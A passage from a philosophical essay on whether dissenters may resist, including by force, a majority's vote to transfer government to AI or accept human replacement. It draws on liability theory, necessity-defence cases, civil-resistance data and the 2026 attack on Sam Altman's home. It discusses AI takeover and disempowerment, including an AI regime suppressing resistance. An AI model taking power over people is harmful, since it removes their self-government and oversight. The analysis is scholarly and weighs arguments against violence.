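They reject the Wrong Restriction and propose the Impermissibility Restriction in its place. The two principles usually give the same result, because wronging people is usually impermissible. The principles differ when an act is seriously wrong but wrongs no one.

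Their main example, Two Policies, adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Alma can conserve her society's resources or deplete them. If she depletes them, people will live slightly better for a century, but people several centuries from now will live much worse, though their lives will still be worth living. Those later people will be different people from those who would have existed if she had conserved, because policies on that scale change who meets whom and when they have children. Bowen and Goodrich stipulate that Alma ought to conserve, and that she chooses to deplete.

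They argue that she wrongs nobody. The people who live with the results would not otherwise have existed, so they are no worse off. Some philosophers say that causing a person to be in a bad state can harm him even if he would not otherwise exist, but the later lives in this example may have little good in them and nothing bad in itself. It is also hard to see how giving someone a life worth living disrespects him.

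Yet Alma seems liable to some harm if that would stop her. Bowen and Goodrich consider the reply that harming her is only a lesser evil, so that she keeps her right and we infringe it for the sake of a better future. They answer that if we infringed her right, we would owe her compensation or at least an apology, and we seem to owe her neither. They also suppose that we can prevent the damage with a blast that will hurt either Alma or Bea, a bystander, as a side effect. If harming Alma were only a lesser evil, we could hurt either of them when their injuries would be equal, and we would have to hurt Bea if hers would be slightly smaller. Most people think that we should hurt Alma. If she is liable and wrongs nobody, the Wrong Restriction is false.

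A second case, Consent to Harm, does not involve future people. Consenter, who used to suffer from migraines and has a good life ahead of him, agrees to let Killer kill him as a side effect of sparing a stranger ten hours of migraine. Enforcer can step in. Bowen and Goodrich hold that the consent is valid, so Killer would not wrong Consenter. They think the killing would still be impermissible, because sparing someone ten hours of migraine is a very weak reason to destroy such a valuable life. They conclude that Killer is liable to some harm even though he wrongs no one.

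They do not think that Enforcer may kill Killer, and they use this as evidence that the consent is valid. If the consent were invalid, Killer would be violating a right to life, and people who do that are usually liable to lethal force. Because he violates no right, his act is less seriously wrong than an ordinary killing, and he is liable to less force.

Bowen and Goodrich give only one sentence to extinction, the case closest to replacement. In it, Carol chooses to cause humanity's extinction. They predict that many readers will think we may impose some harm on her without wronging her, but they do not say how much harm or how she would cause the extinction. If she killed people who wanted to live, she would wrong billions of them, and the example would show nothing about wrongs without victims. It works only if extinction comes about through births that never happen or through deaths that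 everyone accepts.

The article therefore supports the dissenters less than its title might suggest. Both principles state only a necessary condition for liability, and the harm must also be proportionate to the wrong. Bowen and Goodrich say that for some impermissible acts, a person may be liable only to being made to feel a little guilty.

In voluntary version B, the Impermissibility Restriction may even protect the majority. Hardly anyone thinks couples have a duty to have children, and if Ruth's son does nothing impermissible, he isn't liable to any harm. Someone could reply that six million people's permissible choices add up to something terrible, but each person's contribution is small, and humanity continues if the dissenters have children.

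The principle would apply more easily to a government that ran down the country's soil and water because it expected few people to need them. The dissenters' descendants would inherit the damage, and different descendants would have been born under a different policy. A minister who did this would closely resemble Alma. On Bowen and Goodrich's view, dissenters would not wrong him by causing him some modest harm if that were the only way to stop him, though in practice they could first go to court or vote against him.

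### What the rights theorists answer

Thomson and Quong need the Wrong Restriction because their accounts of liability rest on the rights of the person under threat. Frowe is also committed to it, since she holds that a person is liable only if he is morally responsible for a threat of harm to someone who has a right not to suffer it. These philosophers have a good explanation of why liability exists. Each person's right against harm protects him even when harming him would do some good. Only something very serious can remove that protection, and another person's right seems to be the kind of thing that could.

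Susanne Burri, another defender of this approach, adds that liability is "a distinctly localised affair" between the people in a conflict. It doesn't depend on whether an attacker is rich, or whether the world would go better without him. If nobody on the other side has a right that needs enforcing, she would say that defensive force has no purpose. Alma may deserve blame, and if enough is at stake we may harm her as the lesser evil, but we then owe her something for the harm.

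Bowen and Goodrich answer that Alma is liable because of what she is doing here and now, so their view is as local as anyone's. They also suggest that rights matter to liability because we have weighty reasons to respect them, and that other weighty reasons could matter in the same way. Someone who accepts the Wrong Restriction could avoid the problem by arguing that Alma does wrong future people, or that depleting the resources is permissible. Philosophers have defended both views, though neither is popular.

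I find their verdict about Alma and Bea hard to reject, but it is risky for dissenters to rely on it, because supporters of replacement can use it too. Some supporters believe that failing to create splendid successors would be a terrible moral mistake. If they are right, a dissenter who obstructs the programme acts impermissibly, even if he wrongs nobody. Under the Wrong Restriction he is not liable to harm, since successors who never exist have no rights for him to violate. Under the Impermissibility Restriction, the majority could argue that he is liable to some harm.

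The view also sets no obvious upper limit on the force it could justify. Bowen and Goodrich discuss Nour, a seventeen-year-old whose summer job at a zoo requires her to kill some healthy pigs. Activists can save the pigs only by killing her. Most people think she is not liable to be killed, and some philosophers take this as evidence that pigs lack strong rights. Bowen and Goodrich reply that Nour might be liable even if pigs had no rights, provided that killing them was wrong enough. They don't claim this result is intuitive, but they think it is a difficulty for anyone who takes harm to animals seriously, so it should not count specially against animal rights. Still, people who believe they are preventing extinction could easily abuse a theory on which a very grave wrong with no human victim might justify killing a teenager.

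The view also bears on the willing voters in version A. An official who kills someone who has agreed to die may resemble Killer, if the reason for killing is as weak as sparing someone a migraine. The dissenters could then inflict some minor harm on the official to stop him without wronging him. But Consenter is described only as agreeing to die, not as refusing protection. People who vote for their own deaths have come much closer to refusing it, and their refusal is a reason to leave them alone that Bowen and Goodrich's case does not test.

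### Self-government and the bloodless invasion

The dissenters in version C keep their lives and can have children. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes several things that people might lose to AI systems. He calls people incapacitated if they lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, disenfranchised if they lose their influence over the direction of civilisation, and dominated if AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. Version C disenfranchises people by definition, but it need not incapacitate anyone.

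Whether the AI also dominates them depends on whether the vote makes its power legitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who does not disempower his players because he runs their training with their consent and for their benefit. The AI may be like that coach to the six million, but the four million never consented to its power.

A closer comparison is what philosophers call a bloodless invasion. A foreign army crosses the border to take over the government. It will kill only people who resist, and daily life will go on much as before. International law allows the invaded people to kill to stop it, and most people instinctively agree, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why the killing would be justified.

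Rodin thinks the answer is no, because a community's independence is not, on its own, worth killing for. He argues from the example of Cadbury, a British chocolate company that Quakers founded in 1824 and the American food company Kraft took over in 2010. Cadbury had its own traditions, its own model village and very loyal staff, and within a day of the takeover its chairman, chief executive and finance chief had left. It was a community with a shared way of life, which is what defenders of national self-defence say a state protects. Yet nobody thought that its employees were entitled to shoot anyone to keep it independent. The John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer that its employees own and run democratically, would have no better claim to armed defence.

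The comparison is less damaging to states than Rodin thinks. An employee who hates the new management can resign and work elsewhere, but a citizen usually cannot leave a state's jurisdiction so easily. Rodin himself points out that states, unlike companies, can imprison or conscript people. Losing a say over that much power is worse than losing a good employer, though this does not settle whether it is bad enough to justify killing.

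Rodin separates political aggression, which aims at control, from what he calls genocidal aggression, which threatens the vital interests of a large part of the population. He uses the second term more broadly than the Convention does, to include any attack that leaves people without a working state. Version C is at most political aggression, as long as the AI can govern. If the transfer broke down halfway and left nobody able to run the courts or the water supply, the dissenters would have vital interests to defend.

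Rodin also considers a highwayman who says "your money or your life." The highwayman threatens the money directly and the life only if the victim resists. Locke thought this let the victim kill the highwayman. Rodin replies that the threat to life is a reason to hand over the money. Suppose you know an unstable man who is obsessed with his receding hair and keeps a gun in his desk. Teasing him about his hair would normally be harmless, but it would be wrong if he were likely to shoot the people in the room. He would be chiefly to blame for their deaths, but you would have some responsibility too.

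Political aggressors are usually dangerous only if resisted, and the people they would kill are often the defenders' own relatives and neighbours. Rodin imagines an armed man who moves into your house, eats your food and makes your family work for him. He will hurt nobody unless you resist. You could defeat him, but one of your children would probably die. Rodin suspects most people would think it wrong to resist until the man was likely to kill someone anyway. By this argument, even a peaceful barricade can be wrong if the invaders will respond by shooting. Rodin's argument about threats claims only that wars against political aggression are often self-defeating, though Steinhoff takes him to mean that they cannot be justified even in principle.

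### Lazar, Fabre and Frowe

Lazar accepts many of the same premises and draws nearly the opposite lesson. His target is reductionism, the view that killing in war is justified only by the principles that govern killing in ordinary life. In outline he argues as follows:

1. In ordinary life, people may kill someone who is not to blame for a threat only in order to protect vital interests.
2. Any real war of defence kills many people who are not to blame for the threat.
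3. A purely political invasion does not threaten vital interests.
4. So, if reductionism is true, nobody may fight a war against such an invasion.
5. But a people may fight one, so reductionism is false.

To support the third step, Lazar supposes that Scotland left the United Kingdom after a referendum. People in the rest of the country would lose political control of Scotland, but their loss would be nothing like death or kidnapping. He also imagines a woman who, through no fault of her own, has an accident outside a man's house, which keeps him from driving to the polling station to vote. Lazar thinks the man may not harm her to clear the road, even if this happened at every election. He says that even long-term disenfranchisement is not important enough to justify killing innocent people.

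This matters in version C because many of the people carrying out the transfer would be honest officials who trusted a fair vote. On the most permissive view Lazar considers plausible, people may sometimes kill a culpable attacker to protect lesser interests, but not someone whose fault is slight. The official is more responsible than the woman with the broken-down car, since he means to end the dissenters' share in government. But if votes are not among the dissenters' vital interests, they still may not kill him to keep their votes.

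On Lazar's view, the dissenters also cannot claim to be defending their lives merely because the AI's guards would shoot them if they fought. He distinguishes an invader who threatens to kill anyone who resists from one who uses lethal force only to defend himself. A defender cannot justify attacking the second kind by citing the force that his own attack would provoke. Otherwise, a woman could justify killing a man for insulting her on the grounds that he would fight back, which assumes that her attack was justified in the first place.

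Lazar thinks lethal defence against an invader who promises to kill all who resist is probably justifiable on ordinary principles. The dissenters therefore have a case for lethal defence if the AI would shoot people for sitting in a road, but this argument gives them none if it would only carry them away.

Cécile Fabre, in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, reaches a similar result but still bases her argument on the interests of individuals. She holds that self-determination matters because it is part of each citizen's autonomy and well-being, or helps to promote them. In her view, if invaders never threatened anyone's life, during or after the conquest, their invasion would not give just cause for war. But she thinks that in practice attacks on self-government almost always come with lethal threats, and that citizens may then fight to protect one another as well as themselves.

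History mostly supports her view. In March 1939 Hitler threatened to bomb Prague, the Czechoslovak president gave in, and German troops occupied the city with almost no fighting. The occupiers later murdered most of the Jews who had remained in the Czech lands. With the surrender, they had lost a state that might have protected their lives.

An AI government could be the exception. An army kills partly because frightened soldiers have no other way to restrain a crowd, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might be able to stop all resistance without seriously hurting anyone. Fabre treats a purely bloodless conquest as barely possible, but one might then happen, and on her view it would not justify a war. The dissenters could answer that they have only the AI's past behaviour to go on, and that nobody could make it stay restrained after the transfer. That worry is serious, but a threat someone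 might make later is a weaker reason to kill him today than one he is making now.

Frowe takes up the same difficulty in *Can Reductive Individualists Allow Defence Against Political Aggression?*, and her theory of liability may permit some force, because it requires responsibility for an unjust threat but does not require the threat to be lethal. If the dissenters have a right to their share of self-government, someone who is responsible for wrongly taking it is liable to some force. How much depends on what is proportionate. Locking him out of an office could easily be proportionate, but killing him would be much harder to justify.

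Lazar looks for a solution in values beyond the interests of individuals. Adding up many small political interests won't work, because India would then have a right to kill more people than Pakistan could in defence of its independence, simply because India has more citizens. He suggests that a political community may have a value of its own which its members are entitled to protect, even if a neighbouring community is better in every way. He admits that such ideas have a terrible history, and he leaves open whether anyone can make them work.

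### When the majority invited the invader

These arguments all concern invaders whom the people did not invite. In version C, six adults in ten have asked the AI to take over, which weakens the dissenters' case on either account of the value of self-government. If self-government belongs to the community as a whole, the community has used it to make this decision, and the dissenters would be defending it against the community itself. If it belongs to individuals, each dissenter loses one vote among ten million. That is a real loss, but the six million also have an interest in living under the government they chose.

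We can test this by changing Rodin's example of the occupied house. Ten adults share the house, and six of them invite a stranger to run it. He sets the rules and nobody can overrule him, but he is competent and doesn't hurt anyone. The other four may refuse to do his chores and argue with the six every evening, and they can fairly complain that the six gave away something that belonged partly to them. Very few people would say they may kill him. If he locks the doors so that the four cannot move out, or beats one of them for complaining, the case changes, because he is now attacking their liberty or their bodies, and the invitation from the six did not give him a right to do that.

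Newfoundland went through something like version C. In 1933 the dominion was close to bankruptcy, and its legislature agreed to suspend self-government without a referendum. From 1934 a governor and six commissioners appointed by Britain ruled it, and its people had no elected legislature for fifteen years. Those who objected had a better complaint about procedure than the dissenters in the running case, yet it would be very hard to argue that they would have been justified in shooting the commissioners. But Britain had promised to restore self-government once the country could support itself and its people asked for it. In 1948 they voted, by about 52 per cent to 48, to join Canada instead. The commissioners were also humans answerable to an elected government in London, whereas the AI in version C answers to no one.

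That difference strengthens the dissenters' case for obstructing the transfer. It adds less to a case for killing, because permanence makes a political loss larger but doesn't make it an attack on anyone's body. The dissenters have a better argument if most of them live in one region with its own institutions, as the French Canadians did in Quebec. The majority could invite the AI to govern the majority's own territory, but in the dissenters' region the AI would be much like an invader. The people there could then say that their community had never given up its self-government, and they would have whatever right of defence an invaded nation has. On Rodin's and Fabre's accounts, that right would still not include killing an invader who threatened nobody's life.

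## Who may judge that force is needed, and whether it would work

Even if the dissenters are entitled to use some force, somebody has to decide when it is needed. The dissenters could be wrong about what the government will do, whether a court would help them, or whether force would achieve anything. Locke let each person make that judgement and answer for it to God. Modern legal systems mostly leave it to courts and legislatures, and a citizen who acts first has to convince a judge or jury afterwards that he was right.

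### The choice-of-evils defence

American lawyers have a defence, called "necessity" or "choice of evils", for people who break a law to prevent something worse. Its best-known version is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. The defence covers a person who believes that he has to break the law to avoid harm to himself or someone else. Schwartz, in the University of Chicago Law Review, quotes the three conditions he must also meet:

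- The harm he wants to avoid is greater than the harm that the law he breaks is meant to prevent.
- No other rule of criminal law deals with his specific situation.
- It does not plainly appear that the legislature meant to exclude the defence.

A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard would normally meet all three. But his own opinion settles only part of the matter, because the judge or jury decides which harm was lesser (*Understanding Criminal Law*, 2022).

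Suppose a dissenter in version A blocks the road to stop a vehicle that is collecting people to be killed. He easily meets the first condition, since a death is worse than a blocked road. But he fails the third, because the legislature ordered those deaths and can hardly have meant citizens to prevent them. A sympathetic judge might reply that the legislature approved the killing but never mentioned blocked roads, though the legislature could rule out that defence by adding one sentence to the law.

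Self-defence would not help him either. Section 3.04 of the code allows force against "unlawful force", and the officials in the running case have a lawful mandate. For the same reason, a prisoner on death row who attacks his executioner cannot plead self-defence, even if he is innocent.

Most American legislatures have not gone as far as the code. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* finds that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any version of the defence, although judges sometimes recognise one without a statute. The states that did enact it added restrictions. Hawaii's version, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils*, requires the harm to be imminent and limits the defence for people who were careless in judging that they had to act. New York does not let a defendant rely only on the claim that a law is immoral or unwise. Without such a rule, anyone who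 opposed a law could break it and ask a jury to overrule the legislature.

### Protesters who plead necessity

On 4 December 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador's civil war. They splashed fake blood on the walls and refused to leave. Three of them argued at trial that they had acted to prevent further bloodshed. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), Judge Boochever accepted that their motives were humanitarian but held that they could not use the necessity defence.

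He based this on a distinction between direct and indirect civil disobedience. Direct disobedience means breaking the law that the protesters object to, or stopping the government from carrying it out on a particular occasion when it would cause a specific harm. Indirect disobedience means breaking some other law to draw attention to a policy. The Tucson protesters did not object to the rules about tax offices, so their disobedience was indirect.

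Boochever held that indirect disobedience can never meet three of the requirements for necessity. Courts do not recognise the mere existence of a policy validly adopted by the legislature as a harm. Blocking a tax office does not stop a killing in El Salvador, because Congress would still have to change the policy. Protesters also always have a legal alternative, however unlikely it is to succeed, because Congress can always change the policy.

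Boochever gave a different example of direct disobedience, in which a city council orders the immediate addition of a suspected carcinogen to the drinking water and protesters block the delivery. They would be preventing a concrete harm, and he conceded that in such cases lobbying might not be a real alternative. Similarly, a prisoner in a burning jail does not have to wait in his cell in case somebody lets him out. Boochever said that his rule against indirect disobedience would not cover the water protesters, but he did not say that they would win.

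The dissenter who blocks the vehicle in version A closely resembles the water protesters. If he splashed fake blood in a tax office instead, he would be in the same position as the Tucson defendants. In version C, people who obstruct the transfer are also disobeying directly, and a court might well treat the loss of their vote as a concrete injury. But the legislature can still cancel the transfer until it is complete, so a judge could say that they have a legal alternative. After that, they no longer have this alternative, but obstruction can no longer prevent anything either.

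Other American courts have been more willing to let juries hear necessity arguments. In October 2016, Ken Ward and other climate activists temporarily shut down oil pipelines. The trial judge barred all evidence of necessity. Legal Newsline's *Environmental activist's conviction overturned* reports that a Washington appeals court overturned Ward's conviction in 2019 because he had a constitutional right to present his defence. The ruling allowed him to argue necessity to a jury but did not give him permission to close pipelines.

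A California appeals court rejected a necessity defence from an animal-rights activist charged with trespass. Unusually, though, it held that he could argue he had sincerely believed the defence applied to him, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. A law professor and a former prosecutor had told him that his plan was legal, and two of the charges required a specific intent that such a belief could disprove. He could therefore escape conviction on those two charges by showing that he had misunderstood the law.

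### The trial of an AI protester

Protesters against AI have also tried the necessity defence. Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent international ban on developing AI because it expects the technology to cause human extinction. On 22 February 2025 its members chained the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused.

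Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first of them to stand trial in the city. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity and subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the danger, but the court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified in her defence. In June 2026 the jury found her guilty on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to fourteen days in jail, of which she would serve seven.

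NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher who supported her, said the jury had rejected her necessity defence. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that Stop AI had said beforehand that the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction from AI. But the verdict does not show what the jurors thought of that threat. They may have doubted it, or believed in it but thought that chaining a door would do nothing to reduce it, or concluded that she could have protested from the pavement. A jury's verdict also does not bind later courts.

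### Rules for a state that protects its citizens

In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Margaret Jones and Paul Milling broke into RAF Fairford, an airbase in England, to stop bombers from taking off. British law lets people use reasonable force to prevent a crime, and the two argued that they were preventing the crime of aggression. In *R v Jones* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that aggression is a crime in international law but not in English law. Lord Hoffmann added that the defendants would have had no defence even if aggression had been a crime in English law, and three of the other judges agreed with him.

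Hoffmann asked whether a court should judge such a defendant as if she were "the sheriff in a Western, the only law man in town". He thought Jones's reasoning would have suited a member of the French Resistance sabotaging a German airfield, who owed the occupiers no loyalty. But Jones lived in a democracy and owed allegiance to a state that "protected and sustained her". She could go to court if she thought the state's actions unlawful, or campaign to change the law if she disliked it. Hoffmann accepted that citizens may refuse to take part in war crimes, but not that they may use force against their country's armed forces because of their own view of the law.

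Hoffmann also considered what citizens may do when the police will not come. If the police are merely overstretched, people may take reasonable steps to protect themselves. In 1981 police refused to remove protesters who were obstructing a survey for a nuclear power station. The Court of Appeal said that the electricity board could use reasonable force to remove them, though one judge suggested putting up a barbed-wire fence instead. If the authorities stay away because they think no crime is being committed, Hoffmann said, citizens must accept this and work through the courts and Parliament. He gave the example of protesters who had threatened to dig up genetically modified crops that the government had licensed.

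Read literally, that rule covers version A, because the authorities do not regard the killing as a crime. But Hoffmann was not considering a state whose officers come to kill the citizen. He said that courts must judge protesters "in the context of a functioning state", where people can settle legal disputes in court and political disputes by democratic means. He also quoted Hobbes's exception for people defending their lives when the law cannot arrive in time. In version A the officers of the law are present, but they have come to kill the dissenter. By Hoffmann's comparison, a dissenter facing them is closer to the woman in occupied France than to Margaret Jones.

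Hoffmann did not extend the exception to people who strike early. Hobbes says in the same passage that it is a crime to kill a man because you expect him to kill you later, if you have time to ask the government for protection. De Garis's Terrans, who would start killing before the machines were ready, would be guilty of that crime as long as a government was willing to protect them.

Germany's *Basic Law* also allows resistance only when no other remedy is available. Under Article 20(4), all Germans may then resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order. Parliament added this right in 1968, along with emergency powers that many people feared a future government would abuse. In 1956, the Federal Constitutional Court had said that any right of resistance could serve only to preserve or restore the legal order, only against an obvious wrong, and only when every legal remedy offered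 too little hope.

While the courts still work, a German has another remedy and so has no right to resist. Once they stop working, there may be no independent judge to confirm that he had the right. If his resistance fails, judges loyal to the new rulers will try him. The clause therefore does little to protect people while they are resisting. It can still influence soldiers and officials who are deciding whom to obey, and it gives a restored democracy legal grounds to acquit the people who fought for it.

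Article 20(4) would apply most naturally to version C, where the majority abolishes the democratic order itself. In version B that order survives for decades, and a woman facing sterilisation would rely on the right to physical integrity in Article 2. Article 2 also protects life, and although it allows the state to interfere with that right under a law, a 2006 Constitutional Court ruling mostly prevents a legislature from using this exception for version A. The court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners, because killing innocent passengers to save others would violate the human dignity that Article 1 protects. A German legislature that voted for version A would lose in court, and the dissenters would not need force if the government obeyed the ruling.

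The dissenters in the running case have no such constitution. Judges there can apply all the usual rules against self-help and still leave four million people to be killed. Those rules depend on citizens giving up private force in return for public protection. In version A the state withdraws that protection, so this exchange gives the dissenters no reason to obey once their legal remedies run out. In version B the state protects them in most ways but may attack their bodies, so the exception to their reason to obey covers only that attack. In version C the state protects them until the transfer, and the AI may continue to do so afterwards, so they largely keep that reason.

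### When thousands of people judge for themselves

Hoffmann quoted a Scottish judge on the danger of letting people act on their own opinions: "It is not only the good or the bright or the balanced" who may feel unable to accept a democratic decision. The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people share aims, and any one of them can take a step that would affect everybody. Each estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. It happens if the most optimistic of them favours it, even if all the others correctly think it a mistake.

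Suppose a hundred dissenters each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the time for sabotage has come. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will act on such a mistake is about 63 per cent. Among four million dissenters with the same error rate, about forty thousand would act on such a mistake.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to the fact that others who could act have chosen not to. They could do this by acting only if most of the group agrees. But the dissenters have to decide which group to count. If they count all ten million adults, the majority has already decided. If they count only people who share their aim of stopping replacement, they could set up an assembly and agree not to use force without its approval.

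John Calvin proposed something similar in the sixteenth century. He told private people to obey even a wicked king, but he thought such a king should be resisted by officials whose job was to restrain kings, like the tribunes of ancient Rome. In the running case, a regional government or the members of parliament who voted no could take this role. They would know more than most citizens about what the courts and the government were about to do, and they would have to defend their judgement in public. They could still be wrong. In England in 1642, for example, king and Parliament each claimed to be defending the law, and each raised an army.

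Requiring a joint decision makes less sense when someone's life is in immediate danger. The nurse whose neighbour is in her cellar knows why the men are at the door without consulting an assembly. The risk of error is much higher for a dissenter who wants to stop the whole programme months before it begins. He has to predict how judges, officials and voters will behave with and without an attack, so he needs evidence about whether force works.

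### What studies of past campaigns found

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made the best-known comparison of violent and non-violent campaigns in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 whose members wanted to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aim soon after its peak and clearly contributed to the result. By that standard, 53 per cent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones.

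They explain the difference mainly by how many people joined. The average non-violent campaign had about 200,000 active members, four times as many as the average violent one, because old people, parents and the cautious can join a strike or a march but not a guerrilla army. Large and varied campaigns also have relatives and friends among the police, soldiers and civil servants, who become less willing to obey orders against them. Independence campaigns did worse, which is discouraging for dissenters in version C who hope to secede. None of the non-violent ones succeeded, and only four of the forty-one violent ones did.

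Chenoweth has since extended the data to 2019. Over the whole period, about half of the non-violent campaigns and a quarter of the violent ones succeeded. But in a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that success had become rarer for both. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of non-violent campaigns and 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded. Possible reasons include smaller turnouts, too much reliance on street demonstrations, and governments that had learned to divide their opponents.

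Chenoweth also noticed that no campaign in the original data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Activists turned this into a rule, though Chenoweth later identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. In a country of ten million adults, 3.5 per cent would be 350,000 people, fewer than one dissenter in eleven. But campaigns of that size usually had the sympathy of many people who stayed at home, whereas in the running case most of the people who stay at home voted for what the protesters want to stop.

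Critics have questioned how the researchers sorted the campaigns. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq argued in 2016 that some of the Central American cases looked much less clear-cut to someone who knew their history. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that people in many supposedly non-violent uprisings had thrown stones, burned buildings or fought the police without firearms. They also found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. If they are right, the data show that mass movements do better than armed groups, but are much weaker evidence on whether a mass movement should avoid all violence.

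Violent campaigns may also start with worse odds, because people often take up arms when peaceful protest has failed or their government shoots protesters. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this by comparing campaigns against similar governments, and non-violent campaigns still did better. However, they could allow only for differences they could measure, such as a government's type and military power. They could not measure how determined its leaders were to stay in office.

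### How violence affects public support

The dissenters need a little more than a million yes voters to change their minds, so the effect of violence on bystanders matters a great deal. In 2021, Nima Orazani and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments on this effect. Participants read about a real or invented movement that used violent or non-violent methods, then said how much they supported it.

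Non-violence increased support by about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about a non-violent movement would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 57 per cent of the time. The estimated average effect of violence was slightly negative but close to zero, with a margin of error that ran from a small loss of support to an even smaller gain. So non-violence did better in the experiments, but they don't show that violence drives people away.

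Reading an article for a few minutes is very different from living in a city where people are fighting. In a 2020 paper, the political scientist Omar Wasow studied real protests from the American civil rights era. Counties near non-violent Black-led protests moved towards the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. He estimates that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points in 1968, perhaps enough to decide that year's presidential election. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Violence does not always cause a backlash, but a group that depends on voters' goodwill takes a large risk by using it.

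Even the largest benefit that Wasow found for non-violence is well short of the ten points the dissenters need, so protest alone would be unlikely to reverse the vote. The dissenters would also need yes voters to have doubts of their own and time to act on them.

### A decision that nobody can repeat

There are good reasons to doubt that the success rates in the original data apply to version A. If they did, the dissenters would be foolish to choose violence, because it would cut their chance of success from 53 to 26 per cent, and that drop would mean more than a million additional deaths on average.

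The people in the campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan studied wanted a different government or a country of their own. When they failed, the survivors could often try again. Polish workers lost in 1981, when the government declared martial law and banned their union, Solidarity, but they won in 1989. If a method works half the time and people can try it twice, the chance of at least one success is 75 per cent. The dissenters in version A may get only one attempt, and data on repeated struggles cannot settle how much risk they should take with it.

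Non-violent campaigns work largely because rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers who won't shoot, clerks who stop processing forms, and workers who stop producing. An AI that could do all those jobs would end that dependence, and AI guards would have no relatives among the protesters. Dissenters therefore have a reason to act before the transfer, while the government still depends on people. This is not a reason to use violence, because the same AI would probably defeat an armed uprising even more easily than a non-violent campaign.

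Few of the campaigns challenged a policy that most citizens had just approved in a fair vote. Most opposed dictators or foreign occupiers and could claim to speak for the people. The dissenters cannot claim this, which may lower their chances whichever method they choose.

A few closer parallels to version A come from the camps and ghettos of the Second World War. In October 1943 prisoners at the Sobibor death camp in occupied Poland killed some of their guards and broke out. About 300 of the 600 people there escaped, and about fifty survived the war. The revolt did very little to stop the Nazi programme of murder, but it worked for those fifty people, whom the Germans would almost certainly have killed if they had stayed. A person under attack therefore cannot use campaign statistics to decide whether to defend himself, because he does not need to stop the programme to survive it.

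In other cases resistance cannot save even the person who resists. On the usual account of necessity, harm that prevents nothing cannot count as self-defence. The philosopher Daniel Statman rejected this conclusion in a 2008 paper. He discussed the Warsaw Ghetto uprising, whose fighters knew they would lose, and a woman who cannot stop several men from raping her but could injure one of them. He argued that such people may still fight back because they are defending their honour, which their attackers also threaten. His argument covers force against the attackers, not against people who merely voted for the killing.

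### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. He had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Two days later, police arrested two more people after a gun was fired near the house, though it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman.

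The suspect had been active on a chat server run by Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

The attack differs from the case discussed here because no country had voted for replacement and no government had ordered anyone's death. The arguments that might permit force in version A did not apply to Altman, who was not about to kill anyone. The dissenters in version A can also point to a public order with a date on it. Someone who thinks these differences are too small to matter, because he believes AI companies are endangering everybody, is relying on his own forecast of a disaster.

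People who regard AI as a threat to human survival had argued against violence before the attack. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many ways violence would increase the danger. Governments would treat worries about AI as a security threat and discuss them in secret. Companies would stop letting outsiders inspect their work, and frightened executives might hurry to finish it. China would probably refuse to deal with a movement that used violence, which would end any hope of an international agreement. The essay adds that any situation can get worse, so even someone who thinks extinction is 98 per cent likely should care if violence raises the likelihood to 99.

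Most of these claims are predictions with little evidence. One reader replied that violence would come from a separate faction, and that few people blame ordinary environmentalists for the small groups that commit sabotage. Another pointed out that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to post corrections, so the author would not learn which arguments were weak. The author agreed and explained that he had not set out the best case for violence because he feared people would quote it out of context.

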